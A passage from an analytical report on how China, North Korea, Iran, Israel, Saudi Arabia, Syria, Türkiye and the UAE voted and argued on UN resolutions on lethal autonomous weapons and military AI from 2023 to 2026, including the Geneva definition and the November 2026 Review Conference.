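Three of the four silent states are Arab, so they may have been following a group position. The Arab Group took common positions on other subjects that day. All 21 Arab members of the UN abstained on one paragraph of the small arms text and one of the ammunition text, and Jordan explained on the group's behalf that the two texts confused conventional weapons with ammunition.

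The same states split on autonomous weapons. Seventeen voted for Austria's draft, including Egypt, Jordan, Iraq and Algeria. Saudi Arabia, Syria and the UAE abstained, and Somalia has no recorded vote. Jordan's statement for the group did not mention autonomous weapons.

The Gulf states did not share a position either. Of the six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council, Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman and Qatar voted yes, while Saudi Arabia and the UAE abstained. The UN General Assembly roll call for December shows the same division. Saudi Arabia and the UAE voted the same way on only three of the eleven paragraphs.

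The Non-Aligned Movement, a much larger group of mainly developing countries, was also divided. Indonesia, Egypt and Pakistan voted yes, India voted no, and five members (Iran, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria and the UAE) abstained. According to the United Nations list of proposals, Indonesia submitted seven drafts on the movement's behalf that session, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, environmental norms and the Indian Ocean. None concerned autonomous weapons.

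## How have the eight voted and argued since 2023?

The eight states have split since 2023. The General Assembly adopted further resolutions on lethal autonomous weapons in 2024 and 2025. China, Iran, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye abstained each time. By the end of 2025, North Korea and Israel had switched from abstaining to voting against, and the UAE had switched to voting in favour.

The table's votes on Resolution 79/62 of 2024 come from the UN General Assembly roll call. For Resolution 80/57 of 2025, the committee votes come from the UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025). The final votes come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), a press summary that names only the states that voted no or abstained.

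| State | Assembly, 2 December 2024 | First Committee, 6 November 2025 | Assembly, 1 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Abstain | Abstain | Abstain |
| North Korea | No | No | No |
| Iran | Abstain | Abstain | Abstain |
| Israel | Abstain | No | No |
| Saudi Arabia | Abstain | Abstain | Abstain |
| Syria | Abstain | No vote recorded | Yes or not voting |
| Türkiye | Abstain | Abstain | Abstain |
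| UAE | Yes | Yes | Yes or not voting |
| All states | 166–3–15 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |

In late October 2026 the First Committee approved another resolution with 163 votes in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. That is one fewer than the 164 in 2023, but the total does not show how any of the eight voted.

### What the later resolutions asked for

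In 2024 the Assembly decided to hold "open informal consultations" in New York the following year (Human Rights Watch, 2024). All member and observer states could take part, along with the Red Cross, civil society, scientists and industry. The Assembly also noted the Secretary-General's repeated calls for a treaty, but did not open negotiations. Human Rights Watch attributes the lack of negotiations to a few opponents, notably the United States.

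The consultations were to consider the report that the Assembly had requested in 2023 and the Secretary-General released in August 2024. The report included 58 submissions from more than 73 countries and 33 from the Red Cross and civil society groups. These totals do not show which of the eight sent their views.

The consultations took place in May 2025, and 96 states attended, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). Russia, which had voted against holding them, told the First Committee that a limited number of states had repeated well-known positions, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), an unofficial, automatically generated transcript. Supporters of the consultations did not secure a second round, as the 2025 resolution only encouraged states to hold "further exchanges", without specifying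 where or how.

The Assembly's main new request in 2025 was for the CCW's parties in Geneva to work towards completing the elements of an instrument on these weapons, "with a view to future negotiations". The GGE was already developing those elements. Stop Killer Robots considered the text modest and regretted that it did not launch negotiations.

The 2024 and 2025 resolutions provide a rough test of the objections raised in 2023. China, Israel and Türkiye had warned against a forum that would compete with the CCW. The 2024 resolution created something close to such a forum, while the 2025 resolution returned the work to the CCW in Geneva but pointed more clearly towards a treaty. A state concerned mainly about the forum should have found the 2025 text easier to accept.

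India's votes fit this pattern. India, which had made much the same argument about the forum as Israel, voted no in 2023, abstained in 2024 and voted yes in committee in 2025. Israel moved the other way, toward opposition. China and Türkiye abstained throughout, so the return to Geneva did not win their support.

### Israel's move from abstention to opposition

Israel's votes on individual paragraphs suggest that the reference to negotiations mattered. When the committee voted separately on eleven paragraphs in 2025, Israel supported one, abstained on eight and opposed two. One of the two it opposed was operative paragraph 3, which in the text adopted by the UN General Assembly calls for completing the elements of an instrument with a view to negotiations.

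This fits Israel's statement in 2023 that humanitarian law was sufficient for any future use of these weapons. It also fits Israel's conduct in Geneva, where, according to Human Rights Watch in 2024, Israel, India, Russia and the United States had repeatedly blocked proposals to negotiate a binding instrument. Israel may therefore have kept its position while the Assembly moved closer to what Israel opposed.

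The United States changed its vote at the same time, from yes in 2024 to no in 2025, and opposed both paragraphs that Israel opposed. The two also voted together on other subjects. In 2024 the committee adopted a resolution on preventing an arms race in outer space without a vote, according to Reaching Critical Will. In 2025 Israel and the United States cast the only votes against a resolution with the same title.

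Israel did not always vote with the United States, however. On the autonomous weapons text, the United States opposed two further paragraphs and supported six others, while Israel abstained on all eight. Israel also voted for the 2025 resolution on the nuclear test ban treaty, and only the United States voted against it. The American change may have made it easier for Israel to vote no, but the paragraph on negotiations gave Israel a reason of its own.

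### North Korea's move from abstention to opposition

North Korea changed its vote in 2024, when it joined Belarus and Russia as the only opponents of that year's resolution. The new element that year was a set of consultations in New York, open to every UN member. North Korea is not a party to the CCW, so unlike China or Israel it had no veto in Geneva to protect, and the consultations would have given it the same standing as every other state.

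Solidarity with Russia may explain North Korea's vote against the whole text, since the two countries had also opposed the same two paragraphs in 2023. But in 2025 Russia opposed five paragraphs, while North Korea opposed only one of them, operative paragraph 4, and abstained on the other four. North Korea has no recorded vote on four further paragraphs. It was more cautious about individual paragraphs than about the whole text, and abstained on the call to prepare for negotiations.

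### The UAE's support and Syria's silence

The UAE changed its position more completely. It voted for the 2024 resolution and, in committee in 2025, for all eleven paragraphs and the whole draft. That included the call to work towards negotiations, on which Japan and South Korea abstained although they voted for the draft as a whole.

In 2023 the UAE abstained on the paragraph warning of an arms race and other dangers. The 2024 resolution repeated those warnings and added others, including miscalculation and the worsening of humanitarian crises, yet the UAE voted yes. Since the warnings had not been softened, the UAE's assessment of them, or of the drawbacks of endorsing them, must have changed, though the votes do not show why.

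Syria abstained in 2023 and again on 2 December 2024, and the Assad government fell later that month. A 2025 Assembly resolution welcomed the government's end, according to UN Watch's *Situation of human rights in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025). Both abstentions were the old government's decisions, so they are poor evidence of what its successor thinks.

Syria's new government has not yet taken a clear position in these votes. It has no recorded vote in committee on the 2025 draft or any of its eleven paragraphs. Its delegation attended at least part of the meeting, since it voted for a text on the UN Disarmament Commission. But it also missed votes on several unrelated subjects that session, so its failure to vote on the draft need not reflect a decision about autonomous weapons.

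### How the eight voted on military AI

On 6 November 2025, the same day it voted on autonomous weapons, the committee also approved a broader draft resolution on artificial intelligence in the military domain, submitted by the Netherlands and South Korea. The vote was 163 to 5, with 5 abstentions, after separate votes on fourteen paragraphs. The draft's main new element was a three-day informal meeting in Geneva in 2026, which the Assembly would convene outside the CCW.

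| State | Votes on the fourteen paragraphs | Vote on the whole draft |
|---|---|---|
| China | 14 yes | Yes |
| North Korea | None recorded | No |
| Iran | 4 no, 10 abstentions | Abstain |
| Israel | 3 yes, 1 no, 10 abstentions | No |
| Saudi Arabia | 14 abstentions | Abstain |
| Syria | None recorded | No vote recorded |
| Türkiye | 14 yes | Yes |
| UAE | None recorded | No vote recorded |

On 1 December the full Assembly adopted the text by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. North Korea and Israel again voted no, and Iran and Saudi Arabia again abstained. The United Nations did not list the other four as opposing or abstaining.

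China and Türkiye supported this text after abstaining on the one on autonomous weapons, and Türkiye co-sponsored it. Several of the objections they raised in 2023 could have applied here too. According to UN Transcripts, Belarus complained that the draft did not define its key concepts clearly and that the subject belonged in existing bodies such as the GGE.

The difference is most likely because the military AI text did not point towards a treaty. The Dutch delegate described a "gradual step by step approach" without a fixed endpoint, which is close to what Türkiye had requested for autonomous weapons in 2023. Türkiye's complaint about definitions had also mainly concerned a binding document. This explains China's position less well, because China has said it would support a treaty banning some autonomous weapons. But China has a veto in the CCW, and it could accept an Assembly discussion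 of military AI without weakening the CCW's established role on autonomous weapons.

Human rights law probably wasn't why China and Türkiye abstained on the 2023 paragraph on international law. Russia later objected that two paragraphs of the military AI draft asserted that human rights law applied to military AI, but China and Türkiye voted for both. Israel, which had also abstained on the 2023 paragraph, abstained on both. This is only weak evidence that human rights law was a problem for Israel, because it abstained on eight other paragraphs as well.

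The only paragraph Israel voted against covered the arrangements for the Geneva meeting, which was to be open to all states, international organisations, the Red Cross, academia and civil society, including industry. Israel abstained on the decision to hold the meeting. According to Reaching Critical Will, Israel, Iran and Russia had all helped to force votes on the first military AI resolution in 2024. Israel's resistance to these discussions therefore predates the American change of vote on autonomous weapons.

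Explaining its abstention to the committee, Iran said that states still had a limited understanding of what AI meant for international peace and security. It said it would be premature to claim that international law, humanitarian law and human rights law were "fully applicable to AI", and wanted a comprehensive study first. Iran also defended the right of all states to develop new technologies and said that a few countries must not monopolise them. It called "responsible application" an ambiguous and restrictive notion, and voted against the four paragraphs it associated with it.

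These objections go further than Iran's complaints in 2023, which did not question whether humanitarian law applied. Iran was speaking about AI in general, so the statement does not show that it doubts the law applies to autonomous weapons. But it suggests that a better forum or a definition would not remove all of Iran's reservations.

North Korea may have opposed the resolution partly because South Korea co-wrote it, but North Korea also opposed the text on autonomous weapons, which South Korea did not sponsor. Saudi Arabia's abstentions matched those it cast on autonomous weapons that day, but it supported other disarmament texts, including the one on outer space.

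The UAE's missing votes are more surprising, because it took part in all twelve votes on autonomous weapons later the same day. In 2023 it had abstained on a paragraph about the challenges of new military technology in general, including AI. It may still have preferred a text about a particular kind of weapon to one about military AI as a whole, but an absent delegate is an equally simple explanation.

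A third resolution that autumn demanded human control over the command and communication systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. North Korea and Israel voted against this one as well. France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States also voted no, so the result probably reflects nuclear policy more than positions on autonomous weapons.

### The definition agreed in September 2026

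Türkiye and Iran both objected in 2023 to the lack of a definition of lethal autonomous weapons. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced on 5 September 2026 that 128 countries had agreed on a text defining these weapons. The Netherlands had been overseeing the talks in Geneva.

The CCW has 128 parties, so the figure of 128 seems to refer to a consensus of the whole membership. The UN disarmament office's list of parties includes China, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the UAE. Any of the five could have blocked the text, but none did. They may not all have been satisfied with the wording, since a government can let a text pass and still interpret it narrowly.

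The agreement resolves the simplest form of Türkiye's complaint, because states now have a common text to work from. China had a more specific complaint. It wanted the discussion limited to lethal systems, and its proposed ban covered only weapons with all five characteristics it had listed. Even if states agreed on a broader definition for their discussions, that would leave open which weapons China would agree to prohibit.

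The agreement could even make matters worse for Iran, which is outside the CCW and so had no vote on the definition. If the General Assembly adopts the Geneva definition in a later resolution, Iran will have the definition it asked for, but with wording it could not block.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties considered the GGE's work at their Review Conference in Geneva and agreed on 21 November 2026 to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028, according to the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They left open whether any future measures would be legally binding, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also reports.

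This was less than many states wanted. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on rules that could prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. None of the eight was in this group. Campaigners blamed Russia and the United States for weakening the result. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that others might view it less favourably.

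Israel may have opposed stronger language at the conference. *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* (Mills, 2026), an article on a small AI news site, lists it with Russia and the United States as opposing a binding treaty. The Associated Press and CNA name only Russia and the United States. The claim is consistent with Israel's vote against the 2025 paragraph on negotiations, but this article alone does not establish what Israel did at the conference.

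China, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the UAE could each have blocked the Geneva decision, but none did. Of the five, only the UAE had supported the General Assembly's call a year earlier to prepare for negotiations. The Geneva decision was easier to accept because it did not commit anyone to a treaty and the consensus rule will give each of them another chance to object before 2028.

The outcome also counts against the warning that General Assembly discussions would harm the Geneva talks. After three years of Assembly resolutions, the GGE had agreed on a definition and the CCW's parties had given the work a new deadline. The resolutions may even have helped by keeping up the pressure, although the Secretary-General's 2026 deadline and the end of the GGE's mandate that year gave states other reasons to agree. The objectors can reply that the Assembly held only one round of consultations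 and then returned the subject to Geneva, so it never created a lasting competitor to the CCW.
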